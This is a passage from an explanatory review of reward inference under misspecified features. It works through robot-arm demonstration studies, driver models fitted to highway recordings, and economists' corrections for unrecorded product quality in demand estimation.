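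With few demonstrations, the larger risk is a spurious fit. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a person and a laptop. The models' input was 19 numbers for the positions and rotations in the scene, and each preference involved only some of them. A model given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" with each demonstration needed on average 4.7 times as much data as one also given an indication of which numbers mattered.

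Physical corrections cause a related problem, because someone who pushes a robot arm to change one feature usually disturbs others by accident. Each additional feature adds another weight that the push can alter. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) proposes that the robot assume each push is about a single feature, infer which one, and update only that feature's weight. The person can still correct a different feature with a later push.

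More data does not always make up for a long list of features. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave IRL every variable of a control task plus all their squares and products, and compared this with an automatically chosen subset. On CartPole, where the goal is to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, the full list of 14 features led to an average of 115 steps and the subset to 455, even with 200 expert demonstrations. They suggest noise or spurious correlations as the cause. The length of the list alone cannot explain the result, because the full list did about as well as the subset on two other tasks. One of these, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, has more variables than CartPole and came with only 100 demonstrations. Another possible explanation is that the optimiser fails on some reward functions.

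The same experiments are also evidence against the opposite policy, using a short list of features written by an expert. Features the researchers picked by hand, after several rounds of trial and error, worked on only one of the three tasks. On CartPole, these features yielded 93 steps, fewer than the full list did.

The advice to add features holds where the data are plentiful and varied enough to tell the features apart. A robot that learns from five or ten demonstrations also needs some indication of which features are likely to matter. Hwang and colleagues asked a language model which of the 19 numbers each instruction concerned. When they deleted the rest from the input, the reward model did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because some of the deleted numbers did matter to the person. The model did better when they kept all 19 numbers and only penalised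 it for reacting to those marked irrelevant, which let the demonstrations override a wrong mark.

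## Records of real driving and real purchases

Nobody knows the true reward of a real driver or shopper, so researchers cannot compare it with the inferred one. They can instead check whether a fitted model behaves like the recorded person, whether adding a feature improves its predictions, and whether a feature's weight changes when they correct for what the records leave out.

### Lane changes on German highways

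Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) made the first kind of check in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. Researchers had tested robot cars like the one in the simulated merging study only in simple simulations, either with simulated drivers or with people who steered a car on a screen. Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model from one of these projects, by Sadigh and colleagues, and fitted it to drone recordings of German highways. The drivers did not know they were being filmed. Each recording covers about 400 metres of road, and a car stays in view for about 14 seconds.

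The model has four features. One is the squared difference between the car's speed and the driver's preferred speed. The recordings don't contain preferred speeds, so Siebinga and colleagues used each car's highest recorded speed. Two more cover keeping to the middle of a lane and staying on the road. The last is a bell-shaped penalty zone around every other vehicle, as in the merging study. The zone is the same size for every driver, and fitting determines only its weight. Siebinga and colleagues chose the size by trying several on the first 15 lane changes and keeping one that led to acceptable behaviour most often.

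The researchers knew in advance that none of the four features expressed the German rule that drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free. They therefore left out lane changes to the right and kept 5,581 single lane changes to the left. They treated each one as made by a different driver and fitted a separate set of weights to it.

The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. For each of the remaining 3,279, Siebinga and colleagues put a simulated driver with the fitted weights in the same starting position and traffic as the human driver. The simulated driver also knew exactly where every other vehicle would go. They describe this as a best case for the model.

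| What the agent did | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

None of the people had crashed or left the road. If we count the failed fits as well, the model reproduced fewer than a quarter of the original lane changes. (An agent that changed lane and then hit something counts as a collision.)

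Even the successful agents drove less safely than the people. *Time-to-collision* is how long a car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their current speeds. It was typically about 5 seconds for the people and about 2 for the agents when they crossed the line between lanes. The agents that stayed in their lane tailgated the vehicle in front, whereas people following another car let the distance drift around a comfortable level.

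Siebinga and colleagues warn that average position error can miss failures like these. An agent that hits a car in the next lane may be only a short distance from where the person drove, so its error is small.

### Fits that failed to converge

Siebinga and colleagues traced most of the 2,302 failed fits to the speed feature. A failed fit looks like a software problem, so an engineer might have tried another optimiser instead.

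The noisy choice rule divides by a sum over all available trajectories, and a car has infinitely many. The fitting method avoids this sum by treating the reward as a smooth hill around the recorded trajectory. Its formula includes the logarithm of a number that measures the reward's curvature there. If the weights turn the hill into a valley, this number can become negative, and the search breaks down because a negative number has no real logarithm.

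A positive weight on the speed feature has this effect because it means the driver enjoys deviating from their preferred speed. Siebinga and colleagues examined the slope of the fitting objective at the starting weights. In 97% of the failed cases, it pushed the speed weight upwards at least ten times as strongly as it pushed any other weight. They found no such case among 100 randomly chosen successes. They suggest that a feature that treats a driver's highest observed speed as their preferred speed may not suit real traffic. Under this definition, every driver is below their preferred speed almost all the time. Someone who follows a truck at 25 metres per second and then accelerates to 30 seems to have been content to drive 5 metres per second below their preferred speed.

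But a strong push upwards at the start does not prove that the best weight is positive. Take a model with only the speed feature and a single time step, and let d be the gap between actual and preferred speed. The log-probability of the recorded speed is then

θd² + ½ ln(−θ/π),

which is highest at θ = −1/(2d²). This is negative whatever d is. For a gap of 5 metres per second, the best weight is −0.02. A search that starts at −1 finds a slope of 24.5 there, so even a step of 0.05 times the slope carries the weight past zero, where the formula no longer works. The full model has more features and more steps, but the same thing could happen there. Some of the failed fits may therefore have had a perfectly good solution that the optimiser jumped over. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that fitting might have succeeded if they had forced the speed weight to stay negative, and they leave this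 for future work.

Forcing the sign might only have made the badly measured preferred speed look like a weak preference about speed. The fit would have converged, but a weight of −0.02 describes someone who hardly cares how fast they drive, which is probably false of a driver stuck behind a truck.

### Careful drivers who seem not to mind crashing

Many of the collisions came from fits that had converged. Siebinga and colleagues replayed a random selection of agents and found that many that crashed had learned from a driver who moved into another vehicle's zone.

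Suppose a driver in the right lane is catching up with a slower vehicle and moves left into a gap between two cars. The zones around those cars overlap the gap, so the move takes the driver from a low penalty to a high one in the model. The zones cannot shrink, so the only way to make this manoeuvre probable is to give collisions a low weight. The fitted model therefore underestimates how much a careful driver wants to avoid collisions.

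The agent then uses this weight to choose its actions. The fitting formula models the person as choosing partly at random, but the agent always takes the action with the highest reward. Moving left still lowers its reward, so it stays in the right lane. The penalty for getting close to the slower vehicle is too small to make it brake, so it hits the vehicle from behind.

This feature is wrongly shaped because the zone depends only on distance. A gap of 20 metres gets the same penalty whether it is growing or shrinking. But the driver behind has little to fear if the car in front is 5 metres per second faster, and will hit it in four seconds if it is 5 metres per second slower. Siebinga and colleagues argue that no change to the zone's size or shape would fix this. They recommend a feature based on time-to-collision but did not test one.

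They also point out that fitting the weights made the error worse. Had they chosen sensible weights by hand for the same features, they would have expected badly timed lane changes. To match real drivers' behavior with those features, the fitting procedure lowered the weight that prevents crashes.

### Other explanations for the crashes

Siebinga and colleagues list two limits of their study that could also explain the crashes: each agent learned from a single lane change, and it planned only 0.2 seconds ahead.

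They reply to the first that more data might improve the weights but would not repair the features. This is convincing for the collision zone, because if drivers regularly enter it, more recordings will only confirm the low weight. It is less convincing for the 493 agents that left the road, because the collision zone doesn't explain why they did. One lane change in the middle of a wide highway contains little information about how much the driver minds the edge of the road, so the weight on that feature may be underspecified. Fitting one set of weights to many recordings would help settle this.

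The short planning horizon is a more serious problem. Siebinga and colleagues limited the agents' sideways acceleration to 1.63 metres per second squared, the highest value in the data, so an agent driving straight ahead can move only about 3 centimetres sideways in 0.2 seconds. It therefore compares its present position only with positions about 3 centimetres away, never with the other lane, and the lane-keeping feature favours the middle of its current lane. An agent also has to start braking long before a crash appears within its horizon, because slowing down by 10 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds even at the strongest deceleration in the data.

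An example from Siebinga and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the planning horizon from those of the features. A driver moves into a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a truck much farther ahead. They note that no weights on the four features would produce this manoeuvre within the planning horizon. With a longer horizon, the existing speed feature might be enough. A time-to-collision feature could also partly make up for a short horizon, because it gives the agent information now about a later event. Measuring how much the horizon and the features each contribute would require testing a longer horizon with the old features and new features with the old horizon.

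The model also assumed during fitting that drivers set their speed directly, but in testing the agents could only accelerate and brake within limits. Skalse and Abate's results imply that this mismatch alone could make the inferred reward badly wrong.

The replayed collisions are good evidence that the collision zone gave careful drivers a low collision weight. We don't know how many of the 875 crashes that low weight caused. The study also didn't test the model in a robot car, and in the simulated merging study, wrong predictions sometimes helped the robot.

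### Adding a feature and measuring the gain

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to the same recordings with and without a feature for courtesy, which they define as avoiding inconvenience to another driver. The feature measures how much a manoeuvre raises the other driver's cost above what that driver could have achieved in a better situation, for example if the first car had not been there. It is zero if the other driver is no worse off.

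The data are 153 left lane changes from Interstate 80 in California, 100 for fitting and 53 for testing. Fitting used costs rather than rewards, so a larger weight on a feature means that the driver tries harder to avoid it. The weight on distance from the target lane is fixed at 1 in both models.

| Cost feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target lane | 1 | 1 |
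| Deviation from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Inconvenience to the other driver | not in the model | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so we can't compare the weights within a column. But we can compare the ratio of the speed weight to the smoothness weight across the two models, and it changes by a factor of about 12,000. Drivers seem very keen to keep up their speed in the model without courtesy, but seem to care far more about driving smoothly once courtesy is added. The speed feature may have stood in for courtesy, since keeping up one's speed during a merge also spares the driver behind from braking. It's also possible that 100 lane changes are too few to estimate the weights precisely, in which case they could shift a lot without revealing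 much about what drivers care about. Sun, Zhan and colleagues give no error ranges for the weights.

The model with courtesy also fitted the training data better, but the paper notes that an extra weight would improve the fit in any case. The stronger evidence comes from the 53 test scenes, where trajectories planned with the courtesy feature were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind.

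Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, add concern for others in a different way. They borrow a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, an angle φ that sets how much a driver weighs their own reward against another driver's:

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward.

A driver at 0 degrees is purely self-interested, one at 45 degrees weighs their own reward and the other driver's equally, and one at −45 degrees wants to do better than the other driver. Schwarting and colleagues learned the rewards by IRL and predicted the paths of cars in 92 merges on US Highway 101. They report squared position errors relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

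| Model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all self-interested | 0.947 |
| Best constant angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Angle estimated continuously from recent driving | 0.753 |

Letting drivers respond to each other reduced the error by 5%, but adding the angle accounted for most of the total improvement. What the angle measures is unclear, however. In one merge, the driver in the target lane first seems self-interested, then becomes considerate and drops back, and turns self-interested again once the other car is in. Someone's concern for strangers probably doesn't change that fast. The angle may reflect something the features omit, such as when the driver notices the other car. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but a driver whose lane is about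 to end has good reason to hurry. If the reward doesn't fully capture this urgency, the urgency may look like competitiveness.

A driver's behaviour also sometimes contains too little information to estimate the angle accurately. In a simulated merge where Schwarting and colleagues knew the true angle, their estimate was accurate only while the two cars were strongly affecting each other.

Siebinga and colleagues object that average position error gives only a rough idea of how well such a model captures human behaviour. A model with a 25% lower error could still predict crashes.

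Other studies also suggest that the choice of features matters. Siebinga and colleagues cite Naumann and colleagues, who found that cost functions differed substantially in how well they suited different driving scenarios. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, found that adding a feature for how unpredictable the surrounding cars are improved their model of highway lane changes. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, successfully predicted the movements of people in crowds using a feature that anticipates collisions, similar to the one Siebinga and colleagues recommend.

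When a new feature improves a model, changing the model's other assumptions might have helped as much, so the improvement does not prove that people care about the feature. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) changed the assumption about how drivers reason about each other. Many IRL methods for driving decide in advance which driver leads and which follows. They instead infer from each recording how many steps of "I think that you think" a driver goes through. They report that this explained real driving better, and they warn that wrongly assigned roles can lead to an incorrect reward. For example, if a driver yields because they expect the other car to push in, a model with the wrong roles could easily attribute the yielding to courtesy.

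### Buyers who seem not to mind high prices

Economists use the same logit model for purchases, with products in place of routes. They call the reward *utility*. Their most thoroughly studied missing feature is product quality, which is often hard to record. In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) analysed nearly all car models sold in the United States over twenty years. In its simplest form, their model gives product j the reward

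θ·x + α p + ξ + noise,

where x contains the recorded features, such as weight and fuel efficiency, and p is the price. (They write the price term with a minus sign. Here α is itself negative if buyers dislike paying.) The term ξ covers everything about the car that buyers can see but the data do not include.

Leaving out ξ biases the estimated weight on price, because sellers know about quality too and charge more for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of two cable television packages costs $10 a month more than the other. Its better programmes add 0.8 units to buyers' reward, and each extra dollar subtracts 0.10 units. The more expensive package then has a reward 0.2 lower than the cheaper one, and 45% of buyers choose it. A model that omits programme quality attributes the whole 0.2 difference to the extra $10, so it gives price a weight of −0.02 instead of −0.10. If the company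 then raises the price by another $10 without improving the programmes, the model predicts that 40% of buyers will still choose the package, but only 23% will.

Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, found an error of about this size in real data. They studied how 11,810 American households in 172 local markets chose among an antenna, basic cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. Their data included prices and the number of channels but not programme quality. They estimated a price weight for each income group, first without and then with a correction for the missing quality.

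| Household income | Price weight, uncorrected | Price weight, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below $25,000 | −0.020 | −0.100 |
| $25,000 to $49,999 | −0.005 | −0.085 |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | +0.004 | −0.075 |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | +0.007 | −0.073 |
| $100,000 and above | +0.011 | −0.069 |

Before the correction, the three richest groups, which make up more than half of the households, seemed to prefer paying more. The missing feature also affected the weight on the number of cable channels, so that households seemed to dislike having more of them. The correction made this weight positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

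Economists calculate the dollar value of a feature by dividing its weight by the weight on price, so a wrong price weight also distorts every dollar value. For the poorest group, the option of ordering pay-per-view programmes is worth about $21 a month in the uncorrected model and about $6 in the corrected one. Goolsbee and Petrin, in *The Consumer Gains from Direct Broadcast Satellites and the Competition with Cable*, estimated that satellite television was worth about $50 a year to each household that bought it, beyond what the household paid. Estimates that ignored unrecorded quality and its link with price were almost fifteen times too high.

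*Control Function Corrections for Unobserved Factors in Differentiated Product Models* (Petrin and Train, 2006) compared corrected and uncorrected estimates for cable television, margarine and the cars that Berry and colleagues had studied. In all three cases, the uncorrected model made buyers look significantly less sensitive to price.

The direction of the error isn't always this easy to predict. If the missing feature is advertising, for example, a company might raise its price during a campaign because more people want the product, or lower it because the campaign announces a sale. Buyers would look more tolerant of high prices than they are in the first case, and less tolerant in the second.

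### Correcting a weight without finding the missing feature

Petrin and Train did not measure the quality of the programmes. Their correction works because prices also vary for reasons unrelated to quality. A variable that changes the price but does not directly affect what buyers want is called an *instrument*. Cable companies often own systems in several cities, so Petrin and Train used the average price that a company charges in its other markets as their instrument. A company with high costs charges more everywhere, including where its programmes are no better than other companies'.

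They used this instrument in two steps. They first predicted each cable price from the recorded features and the instruments:

p = γ·z + μ,

where z contains these variables, γ their weights, and μ is the *residual*, the part of the price that they leave unexplained. If a package costs more than its recorded features and the company's general price level would suggest, it probably has some attraction that the data omit. Petrin and Train therefore added the residual to the choice model as an extra feature with a weight λ:

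θ·x + α p + λ μ + noise.

This is the *control function* approach. The residual absorbs the part of the price related to quality. The rest of the price varies with costs, so the model can use it to estimate how buyers react to price alone.

In the corrected estimates, an unexplained extra $10 on the price of basic cable lowers a poor household's reward by 1.00 through the price weight and raises it by 0.83 through the residual, a net loss of 0.17. The uncorrected model combined both effects in its price weight, which gave a loss of 0.20.

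Berry and colleagues' method corrects the same error differently. It gives every product in every market its own constant and adjusts these constants until the model's predicted market shares match the observed ones. Each constant represents the average value buyers place on the product, including its unrecorded quality. The analyst then uses instruments to separate the effect of price on these constants from the effect of quality. When Petrin and Train applied this method to the television data, the price weight for the poorest group went from −0.025 to −0.092, close to the result from their own method.

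The method needs fairly accurate market shares, so it can fail when few people buy each product. Conlon and Gortmaker (2020), in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, found that it seems to get stuck in poor solutions only rarely when the data contain enough information to determine the weights, despite its past reputation for doing so. In that case, a strange price weight is unlikely to come from the optimiser.

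### What instruments require

An instrument has to affect the price and be unrelated to the missing feature, in this case quality. The data can confirm that the price responds to the instrument. But since nobody has recorded quality, the claim that the instrument is unrelated to it rests mostly on an argument about how the market works. For example, a cable company's prices in other markets could serve as an instrument for its local price. If the company advertises nationally, though, demand may rise in all its markets at once, and its prices elsewhere would then reflect the same unrecorded appeal as its local price.

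Petrin and Train checked for this by using the average characteristics of the local population as instruments instead of prices from other markets. Buyers then looked even more sensitive to price. Petrin and Train note that one would expect this if the original instruments had partly reflected demand, so −0.10 may still be too close to zero. Berry and colleagues instead assume that a car's recorded features are unrelated to its unrecorded ones. They call this a strong assumption and a natural place to start. The assumption would fail if, say, the makers of powerful cars also gave them better interiors.

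The correction also depends on the form of the model. Adding the residual works best if missing quality simply adds to the price. But a monopolist sets its price partly according to how strongly buyers would react to an increase, and that reaction can depend on quality. The residual then misses part of the connection between quality and price. *Identification and Estimation in Discrete Choice Demand Models When Endogenous Variables Interact* examines the related case where quality changes how much buyers mind the price. The usual conditions on instruments are then not enough in general, so an economist can use a valid instrument and still get the wrong weight. In Berry and colleagues' car data, a statistical test rejected the assumption that quality merely adds to the reward, and buyers' estimated sensitivity to price rose significantly after a further correction.

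Instruments also make the estimates less precise, because they use only some of the variation in prices. The standard error of the poorest group's price weight rose tenfold, from 0.0047 to 0.0471. The resulting 95% interval, from about −0.19 to −0.01, includes the uncorrected estimate of −0.02. The weights on the two residuals, one for basic and one for premium cable, are 1.7 and 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. The case for the correction therefore rests partly on a second method, which gave nearly the same answer, and on the fact that the corrected model no longer implies that most households like high prices. Petrin and Train describe the precision of the uncorrected estimate as false, since it comes from assuming that price is unrelated to unrecorded quality.

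A corrected price weight helps predict what happens when a company changes the price but not the product. It doesn't show which programmes people like, and it can't predict demand for a new package whose unrecorded quality is unknown.

With a robot, an experimenter can create an instrument. In the kitchen example, placing the laptop at random before each choice would bring its misleading weight of 1.42 down to the true value of zero, even though the model still has no feature for the body. (If the person did care about the laptop, its weight would still be attenuated.) In highway recordings, the gaps between cars instead result from choices by drivers who are all reacting to the same traffic. To correct a distance weight in this way, a researcher would have to find something that changes the gaps but that drivers don't otherwise care about.

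## Robot experiments on detecting a missing feature

Unlike a highway recording, a laboratory experiment can test whether a robot detects a missing feature, because the experimenter can ask people to care about something and leave it out of the robot's model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) with people who pushed a robot arm to correct it, and Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations in 2020. In both papers, the robot estimates β together with the weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the person's actions look almost random under the model, and the hypothesis space is probably too small.

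### Estimating the weights and β together

An ordinary Bayesian robot only compares its hypotheses with one another. Suppose it has only two candidate goals, and a movement has a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a billion under the second. The robot then assigns a probability of 99.9% to the first goal, although neither goal explains the movement. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in a simulated robot arm that infers its operator's goal and helps to reach it. When the arm followed the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list, the probability of one of the listed goals quickly went to 1, but the estimates of β stayed low for all of them.

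Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot keep a joint belief b(θ, β) over weights and rationality, and update it after each demonstration τ:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) b(θ, β),

where P(τ | θ, β) is the noisy choice rule. They again fix the length of θ at one to make values of β comparable. They call β the robot's *situational confidence*, because it reflects how well the robot's features explain what the person did. The robot raises a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold. It can then stop and ask the person what they meant, or ignore the input.

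The robot searches a grid of values for θ and β. Each of its three features can have an importance of 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 19 different directions for θ after rescaling, and β can take nine values from 0.01 to 100. The threshold has no natural value, so Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set it.

A low β also protects the robot without any threshold. When β is 0, all trajectories are equally probable under every θ, so a demonstration leaves the belief about θ unchanged.

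One simulated demonstration used a trajectory optimiser to keep the cup away from the person's body. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, so its belief spread over all values of θ at the lowest values of β. A real person's demonstration of keeping the cup near the table was imperfect, but the robot had a feature for distance from the table. It inferred the right θ and a fairly high β, which means it judged the person to be far more rational than the simulated demonstrator.

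### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

In the 2020 study, twelve people guided a real seven-joint robot arm through the kitchen task. The robot always had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop, but the instructions changed.

When the instruction was to keep away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β on the right weights. For one of them, β peaked at 100, the highest value on the grid. When all twelve demonstrations were combined, the robot still found the right weights, but β fell to about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop.

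When people were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, no θ was clearly more likely than the others, and β was low under all of them. Combining the demonstrations lowered β further. Clumsiness probably doesn't explain this, since the same people had little trouble steering the arm around the laptop.

The table feature caused a different problem. Its total is lowest when the cup drops straight to the tabletop and then skims along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration gave no clear answer, although all twelve together led to the right θ with a reasonably high β. Bobu and colleagues say the feature is hard to demonstrate well. But it may also have the wrong shape, if people who want a cup kept near the table have a smooth descent in mind. The estimate of β would be much the same in either case.

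### People who avoided their own body and seemed to avoid the laptop

In another test, the person was in a different position but again had to keep the cup away from their body. Some of the paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. The laptop feature explained these paths well, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop, and it did not detect that a feature was missing.

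Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body, and the robot's confidence in every θ was low. When all twelve demonstrations were combined, β was slightly higher for the laptop weights than for the others, but lower than when people were avoiding the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that the robot's conclusions were reasonable because it either found weights that let it do the original task using another feature or had low confidence. This defence works only while the person and the laptop stay where they are, as the misleading laptop weight of 1.42 in the kitchen example showed. With θ fixed at length one, the person in that example, who cares about their body, has a β of 1.42, compared with 2 for someone who cares about the laptop and chooses just as carefully. A threshold of 1 would flag neither. If the laptop and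 body features agreed only half the time, β would be 0 for the person who cares about their body, and the threshold would flag them.

β stayed low in the combined result because some people ignored the laptop. If everyone had avoided both the laptop and their body, more demonstrations would only have made the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

### Measuring wasted effort in a push

People can also correct a robot while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues open their 2018 paper with an example in which a person pushes a robot's arm away from her body and, in doing so, slightly lowers the cup it is holding. If the robot's reward features include distance to the table but not distance to her body, it infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

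The robot has to interpret a push almost immediately, which leaves no time to search over every θ and β. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first. The robot works out how the push u would bend its planned trajectory and calculates the feature counts of the result. It then compares u with all other pushes that would have led to the same feature counts. These all have the same reward from the trajectory, whatever θ is, so they differ only in effort. Let u* be the gentlest of them. With an approximation for the sum over possible pushes, the log-probability of u is, up to a constant,

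(k/2) ln β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²),

where ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push, k is its number of components and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Setting the slope with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The term in brackets is the effort that the person wasted if they only wanted to change features that the robot knows about. In an invented example, λ is 1, a push has a downward and a sideways component, and the robot knows only about height above the table. If someone pushes down by 3 and sideways by 1, the squared effort is 10. A purely downward push would have needed 9, so the bracket is 1 and β̂ is 1. If they push down by 1 and sideways by 3, the squared effort is still 10, but a purely downward push would have needed only 1, so the bracket is 9 and β̂ is 0.11. The sideways effort suggests that they wanted to change something other than height.

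The formula measures waste in absolute terms, which has an odd consequence. If the mostly sideways push is ten times gentler, β̂ rises from 0.11 to 11, so a light, irrelevant nudge can look better explained than a firm push in the right direction. The harm is limited because a light nudge also changes the features very little, and the robot adjusts its weights in proportion to that change:

θ_new = θ_old + α w (φ(τ_pushed) − φ(τ_planned)).

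Here α is a step size and w is the estimated probability that the robot's features explain the push. Earlier methods with a fixed β in effect always set w to 1.

To relate β̂ to w, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve more people to correct the arm once each time it moved. The corrections concerned the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. The robot didn't learn during these trials. The researchers later added and removed features in its model, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes and close to 0 for unexplained ones. The unexplained pushes still changed the modelled features noticeably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned from them.

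### Fixed and estimated β in use

Twelve more people then corrected the arm while it was learning. On two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and on two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature on one task and lacked it on the other. Each person used a robot with a fixed β and one that estimated β, in random order and without knowing how either worked. Before each task, they saw the faulty movement and the movement they should teach, so the correct weights for the robot were known.

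The researchers measured *regret*, defined here as the difference between the feature counts of the desired movement and those of the actual one. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which will be large if a robot keeps learning and unlearning the wrong thing. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

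| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.999) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Distance travelled by the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In one example, a person tried to turn the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot changed the weight on this feature after the pushes and began to move up and down. With an estimated β, it kept the weight nearly constant and moved smoothly. In the survey, people reported less unintended learning with the estimated β. They did not rate the two robots differently on completing the task or understanding what was wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push still doesn't learn its purpose.

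The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same user study, so the second is not a replication. The method relied on calibration pushes for which the researchers knew the right answer. Bobu and colleagues could not automate this calibration, and without it the settings can strongly affect the results. The person and the objects stayed in the same places throughout, so the study doesn't show how well the calibration would work in another kitchen.

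Zurek and colleagues found a similar benefit when a robot shares control with a person. Their robot gives the person a share of control equal to min(1, 1/β̂), using the β̂ for the goal with the highest estimated probability. With a β̂ of 4, the person's input counts for a quarter, and with a β̂ of 1 or less, the person has full control. Eleven people steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. The study compared this method with a standard one that fixes β at 1 and gives the robot more control as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal.

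When the person wanted something the robot didn't know about, such as pouring out the cup, the standard helper pulled the arm towards the wrong goal. People pressed fewer keys and stayed closer to the intended path with the robot that estimated β than with the standard helper. They did about as well as with no help, which is the best one can expect when the robot doesn't know the goal. When the robot that estimated β did know the goal, it helped about as much as the standard helper.

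### Walking around a spill

Treating β as confidence in a model came from work on pedestrians. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues wanted a small quadcopter to fly safely past someone walking through a room (*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, 2018). The robot assumes that the person is taking the shortest route to a known place and applies the noisy choice rule to each step.

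Suppose a person's goal is 5 metres away and each step covers 1 metre. With Fisac and colleagues' reward, a step straight towards the goal is about 33 times as probable as a step 45 degrees to one side if β is 10, but only 2% more probable if β is 0.05. The robot therefore predicts a narrow path for the person when β is high and a wide area of possible positions when β is low.

The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it as the person moves. If the person walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, their steps become improbable under a high β. The belief shifts to lower values, the predictions widen and the robot leaves more room. Older observations gradually count for less, so confidence can recover once the person is past the spill. The robot never learns about the spill, but it can still stay out of the person's way.

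Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with two robots that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

| Situation | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, no obstacle | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three robots |
| Spill missing from the model | Adaptive robot nearly always kept a safe distance, the others came closer | Adaptive robot was faster |
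| Third destination missing from the model | Similar for all three robots | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster |

The adaptive robot didn't have to trade speed for safety. But the walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the quadcopter. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

The same approach works with a black-box model. In one scene in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a driver enters a crossing early while the cars around it stay behind the stop line. A neural network predicts that this driver will wait too. A self-driving car that tracks its confidence in the network detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line. If it doesn't track its confidence, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

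Early versions had to move slowly because the predictions took long to compute, and they handled at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation about 300 times faster by running it on a graphics processor. Their robot updates its predictions 125 times a second and has driven among several people with different goals.

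### Clumsy people and flexible models

A low β can have causes other than a missing feature. The two people who came too close to the laptop lowered β even though the robot had the right feature. In the calibration study, explained pushes had a wide range of β̂ values, which the researchers attributed to differences in how well people made the corrections. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic operator doing a familiar task could look like someone attempting a new one. A person whose planning doesn't follow the noisy choice rule could also get a low β, and Bobu and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish this from a missing feature.

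The distinction matters when a robot is trying to learn, because more demonstrations would help if the teacher is clumsy, but only a new feature would help if the robot cannot represent what the person cares about. It is less important for some other purposes, such as safety. A quadcopter should keep its distance from an unpredictable pedestrian whether the pedestrian is avoiding a spill or distracted by a phone call.

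A high β doesn't prove that the features are right either. Three features were already enough for the laptop to stand in for the body, and each additional feature is another possible stand-in. Like the ten-order trial, this method should work best when the robot has few features. A designer who follows the advice to include many features may therefore get a better model but be less likely to detect a missing feature.

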